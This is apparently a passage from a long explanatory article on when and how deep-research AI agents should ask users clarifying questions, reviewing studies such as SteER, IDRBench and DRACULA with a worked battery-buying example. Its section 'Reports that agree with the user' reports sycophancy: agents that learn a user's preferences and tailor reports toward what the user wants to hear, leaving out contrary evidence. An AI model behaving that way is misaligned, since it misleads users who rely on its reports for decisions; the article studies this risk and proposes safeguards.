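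The difference between Opus and Sonnet also casts doubt on another conclusion from the first experiment, that the effect of timing depends mostly on the task and not on the model. Gulati and colleagues base this conclusion on the fact that ranking the task variants by success rate gives a similar order for each model. But the orders would also be similar if the same tasks were hard for all the models.

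When a late answer causes trouble, the reason may be that the agent doesn't apply it everywhere. In one of the web tasks, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user gave a different starting point. In the failed run, it left the old starting point in the route planner and reported the difference for the wrong journey. A research agent could similarly learn that its user is an investor and add a chapter on market shares, but leave in its earlier recommendation about which battery to install.

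Language models have this problem even when they aren't using tools. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower on average when the details of a request arrived over several messages instead of all at once, because models made assumptions early and relied on them too much. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan et al., 2025) found that performance could fall by up to 60% when new information arrived late in a model's reasoning about mathematics or programming.

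These losses may be partly avoidable. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the simulated users in the 2025 experiment were unusually passive because they didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. Rewriting the user's input before the model responded recovered much of the loss. A research agent could similarly combine a late answer with the original request into one complete request, then check its plan and notes against it.

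### Questions at each stage of a research report

IDRBench is a closer match for deep research, because its agents write long reports. After the main experiment, Feng and colleagues had two of the models repeat 30 of the tasks with questions at only one stage. In this test, the agents asked at the chosen stage without first deciding whether a question was needed. The table gives alignment scores out of 100:

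| When the agent asked | Turns allowed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| Before planning | 1 | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| During the research | 3 | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing | 1 | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| At all three stages | 5 | 78.39 | 63.23 |

The fairest comparison is between planning and writing, since the agent had one turn at each. Asking before planning raised Gemini's score by 2.07 points and Llama's by 8.82, while asking before writing raised them by only 0.55 and 1.69. Asking before planning also helped more than asking during research, even though the agent could ask three times as often then. The commitment model would predict this, because by the time the agent is ready to write, an answer can change which findings it emphasizes but not what it has read.

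The two models gained different amounts from asking again later. Llama got nine tenths of its improvement from the planning turn alone. Gemini got less than half, and its score rose by another 2.61 points when it could ask at the other stages too. With 30 tasks and no repeated runs, small differences, such as Gemini's half point between planning and research, could easily be chance. But the pattern suggests later questions can add to a good opening question, at least for some models.

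This test also favours early questions more than ordinary use would, because the simulated user knows from the start what it wants from every part of the research. A real battery buyer might answer "I don't know" before the agent plans its research and give a clear answer once the agent has found some prices.

### What happens to early answers later in the run

Asking early helps only if the agent is still using the answer when it writes the report, which might be an hour and a hundred web pages later. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents information about a user at the start and no further contact with that user. Their main study used 24 research tasks and agents built on five families of models.

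Each comparison used two versions of the user's background that differed in a single fact. For instance, in a request for a two-week backpacking trip around Southeast Asia, the user was a computer science student from Suzhou, male in one version and female in the other. Judge models then read the agents' search requests, drafts and final reports without being told which version the agent had received, and picked which of the two users each one suited.

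Liu and colleagues scored these judgements 1 if each agent's work suited its own user, 0 if the work didn't distinguish between the two users, and −1 if each agent's work suited the other's user. The average score was 0.15 for search requests (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24) and 0.83 for final reports (0.72 to 0.92). The judges couldn't classify every pair, but the averages were almost the same for the 55 pairs where they could classify both the searches and the reports.

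Information given at the start usually reached the final recommendations, although it hardly showed in the searches. In an exploratory study, the agents looked into the same broad questions for both users in 363 of 390 comparisons, though they often divided their searches between those questions differently. Even when the search requests showed no difference between the two users, the final reports did in 27 of the 28 pairs that the judges could classify.

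Rewriting also rarely lost the user's information. Of 41 final reports that differed from a last draft that suited the right user, 39 still suited that user. This shows only that the agent kept to the information while writing, not while searching, because 84 of the 86 agents that searched and saved a draft saved one only after their last search. An agent that waits until it has a draft before checking with the user will therefore usually have finished its research.

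These findings are reassuring about early questions, but they have limits. Liu and colleagues measured only which user a report suited better. A report could pass this test and still break a budget limit or leave out something the user needed. The searches might also have found better material if the agents had tailored them more. All the tasks were in Chinese, and people did little checking of the judge models. The only surviving human audit covers 13 items, and the two main reviewers agreed on 8 of them. Liu and colleagues scaled up the audit's proportions to give totals for 312 items.

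Such facts barely affected the agents' searches, so an agent might be able to wait until just before writing to ask for them. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because every agent had the facts from the start. In IDRBench, asking just before writing helped very little, but that may be because its agents were missing a different kind of information. Liu and colleagues varied one personal fact and kept the task the same, whereas IDRBench shortened the request itself, so its agents were often missing the scope or emphasis. A buyer's choice between price and warranty is more like the personal fact, because the agent will look up both for every battery anyway. Whether the user is a buyer at all is part of the request, and it changes what the agent needs to find.

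### Asking while there is other work to do

An early question has another advantage if the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of an agent missing one piece of information. The agent can look for it in existing records, ask a person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. For a research agent, the records might be earlier conversations in which the user mentioned their country.

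Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can give an agent reason to ask sooner. In their example, there is a penalty of 1 for each period the task remains unfinished, 1 for notifying the person and 1 for the person's time in answering. A search has a penalty of 0.1 and a 50% chance of finding the information, and a second search won't help if the first fails. The person is available in half of the periods, so the agent waits two periods for an answer on average.

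If the agent has nothing else to do and searches first, it pays 1.1 for the first period and the search. Half of the time, it then has to ask, which adds 1 for the notification, 1 for the answer and 2 for the wait. The expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. The same reasoning gives the other totals:

| Agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
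| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with other work should ask the user before it searches, because it can do that work while it waits for a reply. Searching first would use time it could spend on that work. An agent with no other work would be idle while it waited, so it might as well search before interrupting the user.

The advantage of asking first is small in this example, and having other work changes the decision only when the chance of finding the information is between 0.42 and about 0.53. Whether or not it has other work, the agent should ask first below that range and search first above it.

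The model also depends on the other work being useful whatever the user answers. This is true for a question about the report's format, since the agent can do all its research before it needs the answer. It is much less true when the agent doesn't know whether the user is a buyer or an investor. The agent can collect general facts about batteries while it waits, but it will soon run out of work that suits both readers, and then it has to guess or stop.

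## How can an agent decide during a run whether to pause?

An agent could decide at every branching point whether to let the user choose what comes next. This is more flexible than asking at fixed points, such as before planning and before writing, because the agent doesn't know at the start where the research will branch or how much work each branch will take.

*An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) describes one such agent, SteER. At each branching point, SteER estimates how much unwanted work a pause would save and compares that with the burden on the user. It does this while researching long reports, which the earlier tests of the value of information didn't cover.

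### A tree of questions

SteER breaks the user's request into narrower questions, then breaks those down further as it searches. In the main tests, each question could lead to three more, and the tree had three levels below the request. A full tree therefore has 13 branching points: one at the request, three on the next level and nine on the level after that.

At each branching point, the agent goes through four steps:

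1. A language model proposes five to eight follow-up questions and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. After a search, it also proposes a "wild card", a useful question outside the user's apparent interests.
2. The agent selects three varied questions. It takes the one with the highest confidence, then adds whichever question is least similar to those it already has.
3. The agent decides whether to pause. If it does, the user chooses which of the three to keep and can add others. If it doesn't, it pursues all three.
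4. The agent updates its profile of the user from any reply and researches the chosen questions.

The profile consists of a short description of the user and a checklist of what they would expect from the report. In the tests, SteER started with one sentence about the user and inferred the rest. If a battery buyer keeps a question about savings and mentions plans to move in five years, the agent could add the move to the description and "pays for itself within five years" to the checklist. The profile then affects which questions the model proposes, how the agent scores them and what it emphasises in the report.

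SteER's instructions only let the model add to the profile, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't resolve conflicts between earlier and later replies. If the buyer lost interest in batteries and asked about solar panels, the battery items would stay on the checklist and could keep directing the research back to batteries.

### The pause rule

SteER pauses when the expected gain is greater than the cost. The cost is

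cost of a pause = C₀ × (1 + p ÷ T).

C₀ is the base cost, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for users who dislike interruptions. A direction is a main branch from the request, including everything below it. p is the number of times the agent has already paused in the current direction, and T is the number of pauses it assumes the user will tolerate there. SteER gets T by dividing the user's total tolerance evenly among the directions.

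The gain comes from branches that the user would drop:

gain = Σ (execution cost − utility), summed over the dropped branches.

Execution cost represents the work of exploring a branch and everything below it. If that comes to N questions, the execution cost is N ÷ (N + 1), which is always below 1. Utility is what the report would gain from the branch:

utility = alignment gain + 0.5 × exploration bonus + 0.5 × information gain.

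Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Alignment gain is how much better the findings would cover the user's checklist. The exploration bonus is higher for topics the agent has rarely covered, and information gain is higher when the findings would differ from what the agent already knows. The published formulas for alignment gain and information gain use a branch's findings, but the agent has to decide before researching the branch. Ai and colleagues call these values predictions but don't explain how the agent makes them.

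The agent also has to guess which branches the user would drop. It puts a range around each branch's utility, wider when its confidence is low. It assumes the user would drop any branch whose range falls entirely below the leading branch's.

### A pause in the battery report

Suppose the agent has divided a battery buyer's report into three directions: costs, products and installation. The base cost is 0.7 and the user's total tolerance is 3, so the tolerance for each direction is 1. Within costs, the agent is considering three questions, with these invented scores:

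| Question | Utility | Execution cost | Expected choice | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much would a battery save on this tariff? | 0.8 | 0.65 | Keep | None |
| What does the grid pay for exported power? | 0.3 | 0.65 | Drop | 0.35 |
| What is a used battery worth? | 0.2 | 0.65 | Drop | 0.45 |

The gain is 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.80. The agent hasn't paused in this direction yet, so the penalty for a pause is 0.7 × (1 + 0 ÷ 1) = 0.7. This is less than the gain, so the agent asks. If it later reaches a similar choice about costs, the penalty for a second pause would be 0.7 × (1 + 1 ÷ 1) = 1.4. That is more than 0.80, so the agent would pursue all three questions without asking. The penalty for a first pause in the products direction would still be 0.7.

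In SteER itself, the execution cost depends on how far down the tree the agent is. With the same three utilities, the gain would change as follows:

| Level of the three questions | Questions in each branch | Execution cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 0.93 | 1.36 |
| Second | 4 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Third | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the penalty for pausing is 0.7, the agent would pause on the first two levels but not on the third. The rule therefore makes pauses more likely early in a run, when dropping a question also removes all the work below it.

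The cost formula fits less well with the reasoning behind it. Ai and colleagues suggest that a user may tolerate several questions about one topic but get frustrated by questions scattered across many. Yet with the figures above, three pauses in one direction add up to 0.7 + 1.4 + 2.1 = 4.2, while one pause in each of the three directions adds up to only 2.1. The formula does assign repeated pauses a higher cost when there are more directions, but for a fixed set of directions, it assigns a lower cost to scattered questions than to grouped ones.

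### What the gain leaves out

SteER's formula counts only the work saved by dropping branches. It leaves out the value of new directions, which the user can add at every pause. Suppose the three questions about costs all had a utility of 0.8. The agent would expect the user to keep all of them, so the gain would be zero and it wouldn't pause. It would then never learn that the buyer mostly wants protection from power cuts. The formula also leaves out the value of information from a reply that could help with later choices, such as the buyer's plan to move.

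The rule also differs from the value of information, which depends on the agent being unsure what the user will say. SteER pauses when it predicts that the user would drop some branches. According to its formula, it could drop the two weak questions itself and gain the same 0.80 without interrupting the user. A pause makes sense only because the agent's prediction might be wrong, but the formula doesn't include that possibility.

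SteER can even make an unsure agent less likely to ask, because it puts a wider margin around each question's utility when the agent's confidence is lower. In the battery example, the three utilities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If the agent's confidence in each question is 0.8, the margin is 0.12. The leading question's utility could be as low as 0.68, which is still above the next question's maximum of 0.42, so the agent expects the user to drop both weaker questions. If its confidence is 0.4, the margin grows to 0.36. The leading question's utility could then be as low as 0.44, while the others could reach 0.66 and 0.56. The agent now expects the user to keep all three, so the gain from asking falls to zero. The model's confidence ratings also reflect how relevant and useful a question seems, so they don't measure doubt alone.

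A fuller rule would compare pursuing every branch, silently dropping the weak ones, and asking the user. The value of asking would include the chance to correct a wrong guess and to learn something new. But this rule would require more estimates, and the ones SteER already uses are hard to make.

### Predicting what people will drop

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can predict this kind of choice. Over five weeks, 19 computer science researchers picked questions that interested them from a pool of real requests to a research agent. For each question, a model proposed up to eight ways to shape the report, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researchers selected the ones they wanted. This produced 8,103 choices.

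Five language models were then tested on predicting the choices. With 1,000 examples drawn from all the researchers, they did little better than random guessing, especially on proposals that weren't tailored to a particular researcher. Predictions improved most when the models were given the same person's past choices, but this help was limited because the researchers sometimes disagreed with their earlier choices when their goals changed.

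A SteER agent starts with one sentence about its user and sees only a few choices in a run, so its first guesses may be poor. That is a good reason not to drop branches silently, but it also makes the agent's estimate of what a pause will save unreliable. If the battery buyer decides to keep the question about exported power, the pause saves only 0.45, less than the 0.7 needed to justify it. If they keep all three questions, it saves nothing. The battery example assumes that the user will keep one in three, whereas researchers had selected 68% of the proposals in Balepur and colleagues' test data. The gap between these rates suggests that an agent could easily overestimate how much a pause will save, although choosing sections for a report isn't the same as choosing branches of a search.

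An agent that remembered a user's choices from earlier reports would have more information for deciding whether to pause. It would still need to notice when someone who usually wants technical detail is asking for a quick summary to show a colleague.

### How well the reports matched their users

Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 research questions. For each question, they had a language model invent one to three people who might ask it and write a checklist of five to eight things each person would want covered. A simulated user, given one person's profile and checklist, answered the questions SteER asked.

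A judge model then gave each report an alignment score from 0 to 100 for how fully it covered the checklist. It also scored focus, the share of the report's key points that addressed something on the list. The table compares SteER with two open-source agents, GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research, and with a research model from OpenAI:

| System | Information about the user | Alignment | Focus | Breadth | Insight |
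|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | None | 66.63 | 78.42 | 88.40 | 76.60 |
| GPT-Researcher | One sentence | 74.59 | 81.68 | 88.71 | 75.52 |
| GPT-Researcher | Full profile | 79.48 | 83.83 | 90.31 | 79.05 |
| Open Deep Research | Full profile | 77.20 | 86.10 | 87.62 | 73.18 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | Full profile | 75.72 | 86.02 | 87.36 | 85.01 |
| SteER | One sentence, then replies | 85.70 | 86.45 | 91.29 | 83.04 |

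SteER scored 6.22 points higher on alignment than the best competing agent, even though that agent had the full profile from the start. It led on focus by only 0.35 points, and OpenAI's model scored higher than SteER on insight.

The alignment result is less surprising than it looks because the simulated user had the answer key, as in IDRBench. Here, the key was the checklist that the judge used for scoring. Ai and colleagues don't make clear whether the full profile they gave the other agents included the checklist. If it didn't, SteER had access to useful information that the others lacked.

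The comparison also doesn't show how much pausing contributed, because it doesn't include a version of SteER that never pauses. Other parts of the system helped. In a separate test, removing information gain from the utility formula lowered alignment from 85.82 to 82.81, and removing the varied selection of questions lowered it to 84.57.

The judge's scores are also only a rough guide to what people would think. Ai and colleagues compared its ratings of individual checklist items with people's and found a correlation of 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

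### Fewer pauses, slightly worse alignment

The base cost strongly affected how often SteER paused. At a base cost of zero, the median run had about 10 pauses. At 0.4 or above, runs averaged fewer than three, and at 0.8 or above the median was below two. Alignment generally fell as pauses became rarer, with a small peak at around 0.7, the value Ai and colleagues chose for the main comparison.

The simulated user's choices and suggestions covered about 95% of its checklist at a base cost of 0.1 and about 85% at 1.0. So even a few pauses conveyed most of what the user wanted.

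Ai and colleagues also report alignment per pause, which was much higher when SteER paused less. If this is the whole score divided by the number of pauses, as the name suggests, it overstates the benefit of pausing rarely, because most of the score doesn't come from pauses. GPT-Researcher scored 74.59 from one sentence without pausing. A report that scored 85 after two pauses would get 42.5 per pause, while one that scored 87 after ten would get 8.7. It would be more useful to ask whether the user would answer eight more questions to gain 2 points.

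For comparison, Ai and colleagues had a language model decide when to pause, guided only by a written prompt. It paused far more than the three times the simulated user was supposed to tolerate. The prompt may have caused this, because it listed two reasons to pause and none to proceed. It also didn't mention the burden on the user or how often the agent had already paused.

In IDRBench, Feng and colleagues gave models a more balanced prompt, which said that questions burden the user and slow the research, and told the models how many chances to ask they had left. During the research stage, GPT-5.1 used an average of 0.43 of its three chances and Grok-4.1-Fast used 0.29, but Llama-4-Maverick used 2.84. A prompt can therefore get some models to ask sparingly. SteER's formula is easier to adjust, because a designer can raise one number instead of rewriting the prompt.

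### Readers who were never interrupted

Ai and colleagues also had twelve graduate students in computer science and language technology compare pairs of reports on 20 of the questions. Each pair had one report by SteER and one by another system, and the students were not told which was which. They judged the reports from the point of view of the invented user, using that user's checklist.

Across 58 comparisons, raters preferred SteER's report for alignment in about 86% to 90% of cases, depending on the competitor, and for focus in about 83%. On a scale from 0 to 2, they gave its coverage of the checklist an average of 1.45, compared with 0.83 for the other systems. The published description is inconsistent about whether one competitor was OpenAI's model or Open Deep Research, and 20 questions is a small sample. But the preference for SteER is strong and doesn't depend on the judge model.

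However, the students saw only finished reports. SteER never interrupted them, so their preferences don't show whether better alignment was worth the pauses. They also hadn't requested the reports. Someone deciding whether to buy a battery might prefer a slightly worse report if it meant not having to answer questions.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that real users may contradict themselves, ignore a question or abandon the report if the agent asks too much. They also acknowledge that they have no data on how long SteER takes. SteER's base cost of 0.7 worked well with a simulated user who lost nothing by answering, so it may be too low for real people.

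Research on customer-service agents gives more reason for caution about results from simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate could differ by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. SteER's lead in alignment over the next best system was smaller than that, although the two scores measure different things. Testing SteER with several simulated users would show how much of its lead depends on the one that Ai and colleagues chose.

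### Reports that agree with the user

An agent that learns its user's preferences may also learn to favor what they want to hear. Suppose a buyer is convinced that a battery will pay for itself. Of the questions the agent proposes, they might keep one about government subsidies and drop one about how quickly batteries wear out. The agent would research the subsidies, record the interest in its profile of the buyer and propose more questions like the one they kept. The report could be accurate and well cited but leave out the best reason not to buy.

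Ai and colleagues recognise this risk and propose varying the questions to guard against it. The selection step favours questions that differ from each other, and the wild card is designed to fall outside the user's profile. In their tests, removing this variety lowered both alignment and breadth, so variety didn't make the reports less relevant. SteER also scored 84.19 for balance, slightly above the best competing score of 82.76.

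But questions on different topics can still all favour the same view. The answers to questions about subsidies, installation and brands, for example, could all encourage someone to buy. The wild card may not make it into the final three, and if it does, the user can drop it. Balepur and colleagues found that researchers selected only 49% of proposals to connect their question with another field, compared with 80% of proposals to summarise key points. The tests of SteER didn't check whether users with strong opinions received evidence against those opinions.

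The safeguard also mainly affects what the agent searches for, whereas the user information that Liu and colleagues supplied showed up mostly in the final recommendations. SteER could therefore research battery wear and still mention it only briefly, because the model is instructed to focus the report on the user's interests.

Evidence from other systems suggests that the risk is real, though it varies between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that a stored user profile was associated with 45% more agreement with the user's views for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% more for Claude Sonnet 4, but no significant change for GPT 5.1. In two experiments with people, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) found that conversational search led them to seek more information confirming their opinions than web search did. A system that reinforced their views made this worse,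 and one that challenged them did little to reduce it. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) concludes that its evidence should ease worries about AI as a source of confirmatory feedback.

A stronger safeguard than SteER's would be to reserve one branch for the best evidence against what the user seems to believe, and to research it even if the user doesn't select it. The battery buyer would then at least find a section on how quickly batteries wear out, though the agent would have to do some work they hadn't asked for.

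## What should the agent ask, and in what form?

When SteER pauses, it shows the user a few topics to keep or drop, but a direct question can uncover things a list of topics can't, such as how long someone plans to stay in their house. A good question passes four tests, which are close to the ones Zhang and colleagues use to score a question's value.

Suppose a user writes, "I want to buy a battery this year for our house in Munich, which has solar panels." The agent considers four questions and applies the tests to each:

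| Question | Would the answer change the research? | Can the user answer? | Is searching unable to answer it? | Is the answer missing from the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the battery keep the house running in a power cut? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How long do you expect to stay in the house? | Yes | Yes, roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Do you want lithium iron phosphate cells or nickel manganese cobalt cells? | Yes | Probably not | Partly | Yes |
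| Do you have solar panels? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two are good questions. If the buyer wants backup power, the agent can ignore systems that shut down when the grid does. If they plan to move in five years, a battery that takes twelve years to pay for itself looks much worse.

To answer the question about cells, the buyer would have to do the agent's research. The agent could look up how the two types differ, then ask about something the buyer has a view on, such as whether they would accept a bulkier battery if it lasted longer. The question about solar panels passes three tests but still wastes time, because the buyer has already mentioned the panels.

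The questions that pass these tests change during a run. In IDRBench, Feng and colleagues suggest that agents ask about the type of report and the meaning of key terms before the research, about priorities and gaps during it, and about structure and presentation before writing. Users can answer most of these questions, but they can't easily identify gaps in material they haven't seen. The agent should look for gaps itself and ask the user only which ones matter.

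The same prompts tell agents to avoid technical details. That rules out questions like the one about cells, but it would also rule out asking whether the house has a three-phase supply, which can determine what an electrician can install.

### Choosing by information gain

Several questions may pass all four tests. One way to choose between them is by expected information gain, which is how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

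H = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over everything the user might want.

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when every possibility is equally likely. The expected gain from a question is

expected information gain = H now − Σ P(answer) × H after that answer.

Suppose the agent can imagine eight different reports and considers them equally likely to be the one the user wants. Its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The gain depends on how the possible answers divide the eight reports:

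| Reports that fit each answer | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 bit |
| 7 and 1 | 0.54 bits |
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 2 bits |
| 1 for each of eight answers | 3 bits |

In the second row, the agent has a 7 in 8 chance of being left with seven reports to choose from, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The gain is therefore 3 − 0.875 × 2.81 = 0.54 bits.

In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) show that if the possibilities are equally likely and the number of answers is fixed, the best question divides the possibilities evenly among its answers. A question with more answers can yield more information, but a user offered all eight reports would have to examine each one. They recommend questions that have only a few answers and divide the possibilities evenly.

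In this method, a language model drafts possible solutions and questions, then works out what the answer to each question would be if each solution were the right one. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain after subtracting a penalty, adds the answer to the task description and repeats the process. For a research agent, the possible solutions could be short outlines.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this in a game where a model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. Choosing among five questions by information gain worked better than either asking the first question the model generated or having the model pick the best of five. The advantage was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are now old, so current models may benefit less.

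The method also worked better when it treated the candidate animals as equally likely than when it used the model's probabilities, which suggests that a research agent shouldn't rely too heavily on its idea of a typical user. The agent needs varied candidates, too. Telling the model to make its list "diverse and representative" raised a measure of variety from 0.46 to 0.57 for lists of ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for lists of thirty. This instruction would probably help most when an agent has time to draft only a few outlines.

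### When the most informative question isn't the most useful

Suppose four of the eight reports put prices in a table and four put them in the text. Asking the user which they prefer would yield 1 bit of information. If only one of the eight covers backup power, asking whether to include it would yield 0.54 bits.

But the wrong layout might lose the user 0.5 points, while leaving out backup power might lose 8 points for someone who needs it. If the agent guesses the layout, it has an even chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of 0.25 points. If it assumes the user doesn't need backup power, it will be wrong one time in eight, for an expected loss of 1 point. The question about backup power provides about half as much information as the question about layout, but its value of information is four times as high.

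An agent can reduce this problem by treating reports that differ only in layout as the same. The layout question would then yield no information, so the agent wouldn't ask it.

An agent that chooses questions by information gain can also favour ones that people can't answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume a truthful answer every time and treat "I don't know" as random noise. Suppose a question has four answers that divide the reports evenly, but 60% of users don't know which answer is right, whatever report they want. The expected gain falls from 2 bits to 0.8, which is less than the 1 bit from a yes-or-no question that divides the reports evenly and that everyone can answer.

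*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system for household robots, learned how someone likes to organise their fridge. A language model proposed several preferences that could explain what the person did in two demonstrations. The system then asked the yes-or-no question with the highest expected information gain and updated the probability of each preference. It decided when to stop asking based on the quality of its plans rather than information gain.

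APRICOT stopped asking when it found a plan that would do almost as well, on average, as a plan made for each preference it still considered possible. It could therefore stop while still unsure what the person wanted, as long as the remaining uncertainty hardly affected the plan. Similarly, a research agent could stop asking once one report would suit every kind of buyer it still considered possible.

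In 100 test cases with a simulated user, APRICOT found a suitable preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. It was more accurate than the other methods that asked questions, and it asked fewer questions. But it still often got the preference wrong, even though its task was much simpler than writing a research report.

### Open questions, options and examples

An agent can ask about the same preference in several ways:

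| Form | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | What do you most want the battery to do? | Can reveal needs the agent hadn't considered | Takes more thought, and the answer may be vague |
| Multiple choice | Which matters most: lower bills, backup power or using more of your solar power? | Quick to answer | May leave out what the user wants |
| Sample outlines | Would you prefer a ranking of ten batteries by price or a detailed comparison of three? | Shows what the choice would mean for the report | Takes longer to read, and the reason for the choice may be unclear |
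| Early finding | Every battery with backup power is over your budget. Which matters more? | Makes a trade-off concrete | The agent has to do some research first |

The idea of having a language model lead this kind of questioning goes back at least to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis might follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve.

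In the experiments, GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or gave people examples to judge. It then predicted how the same people would judge new cases. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples chosen without a language model.

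The model's questions often drew out more useful information than these other methods, and people reported that answering them took less effort. The experiments had 388 participants, but only 20 to 30 for each method and subject, so they are better evidence for model-led questioning in general than for any one form of question. GPT-4 also had to predict only simple judgements, which requires less information than planning a report.

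Open questions are the most likely to bring up something unexpected. De Lima and Yang warn that a recruiter who works through a checklist, such as where a candidate has worked and whether they know Python, leaves no room for unanticipated discoveries. A battery buyer who is asked an open question might mention that they run a workshop at home, which the agent wouldn't have thought to ask about.

Kobalczyk and colleagues found that open questions could be more informative in programming tasks too. Asking what a program should output for a given input could reveal more than asking whether a proposed output was right. But a computer supplied the answers, so the experiment didn't measure how much effort each kind of question would take a person to answer. The researchers acknowledge that open questions probably take more.

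Multiple-choice questions take little effort to answer when the options are good. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions, each question offered two options, each with a stated benefit and downside. People gave the questions average usefulness ratings of 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. They asked for changes based on personal preference after 11% of the assistant's answers, compared with 19% when it hadn't asked any questions. However, two researchers had rated 54 questions drafted by a model and kept the best 18, and a research agent's questions won't usually be screened this way.

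When an agent offers only poor options, a busy person might just click the closest one, whereas IDRBench instructed its simulated user to ignore misleading options. Adding "something else" and "no preference" to the list would make it easier to reject the other options.

A choice between outlines is harder to interpret. Someone who prefers a ranking of ten batteries by price may care about price or may just want more batteries to choose from. The agent can avoid this ambiguity by making the outlines differ in only one respect, or by asking the user why they chose the one they did. It should also ask for only a few comparisons, since people who spent half an hour comparing pairs of robot settings found it exhausting.

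### When people decide as they answer

People often form a preference while answering, like the buyer who doesn't realise that backup power matters until the agent asks about it. Li and colleagues report that their questions raised considerations users hadn't anticipated. This can make the report more useful, but it also means a question's wording can influence the answer.

For example, "Do you want your home to be protected in a power cut?" encourages a yes. "Would you pay more for a battery that can run your fridge in a power cut?" may get a different answer from the same person, because it mentions the downside. Pairing benefits with downsides, as Zheng and colleagues did, is a sensible way to reduce the influence of wording.

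The choice of options matters too. If the agent offers only lower bills and backup power, it may never learn that the buyer mainly wants to reduce their carbon emissions. The order could also affect the answer, since someone with no settled view may take the first option that sounds acceptable. A designer could test this by varying the order between users and checking whether each option is chosen more often when it comes first.

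An agent can't easily tell whether it has helped a particular user discover a preference or has suggested it to them. When the user's answer has a large effect, the agent can state the consequence, such as "I'll leave out the three cheapest batteries because they don't provide backup power." A buyer who said yes only because backup power sounded sensible then has a reason to reconsider.

### How many questions at once

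IDRBench allows one or two questions per turn, each on a single aspect and no longer than three sentences. The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* tells the agent to ask two or three questions before research starts, and not to ask for information the user has already provided. Neither source compares different numbers of questions, so these limits are best treated as rules of thumb.

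Grouping questions saves the most attention in the middle of a run. In the earlier invented figures, a question asked twenty minutes in took 15 seconds to answer but 1 minute 50 seconds of attention in total. Three separate interruptions would take 5 minutes 30 seconds, while one interruption with three questions would take 2 minutes 20 seconds. Just before the run, when the user is still at the screen, three questions would take 45 seconds whether or not they were grouped.

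Asking one question at a time lets the agent adapt to each answer. For example, if the user is an investor, the agent doesn't need to ask about the electricity supply in their house. So before a run, the agent can first ask the question that affects the others and wait for the reply. After the run starts, it should usually group its questions and make some conditional, such as "If you own the house, do you have a three-phase supply?"

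Even a few questions can take a while to read. On IDRBench's English tasks, the questions in one turn averaged from 140 tokens for Llama-4-Maverick to 262 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or roughly 100 to 200 words. The simulated user's replies averaged over 100 tokens. Many people would type much less, so an agent may learn less per turn from a real user than from the simulated one.

### Do better questions lead to better reports?

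Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, looked at the clarifying questions that Qwen's research agent asks before it starts work. Using a judge model and human evaluation, they found that better questions tended to come with better reports. They don't say in their discussion how strong the correlation was.

Good questions may have improved the reports, but the correlation could also have other causes. A model with extensive knowledge of batteries will probably ask better questions and write a better report, even if it doesn't use the answers. A clear request could also make both tasks easier. And users may reply in more detail to thoughtful questions, so part of the benefit could come from their extra effort.

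A fairer test would randomly assign the same requests good questions, poor questions or none, then have the same agent write all the reports. Real users would need to answer the questions, because a simulated user might answer a poor question in detail. In the web search experiment about Bellevue, people found more correct results with good questions than with poor ones, which makes a causal effect plausible. But they did their own searching, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would use their answers.

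### Recording the answer

An answer helps only if the agent uses it. In OpenAI's sample system, one model writes the questions and another combines the request and the replies into detailed research instructions. These instructions must include every detail the user gave. If the user hasn't specified something important, the second model should mark it as open instead of inventing a preference.

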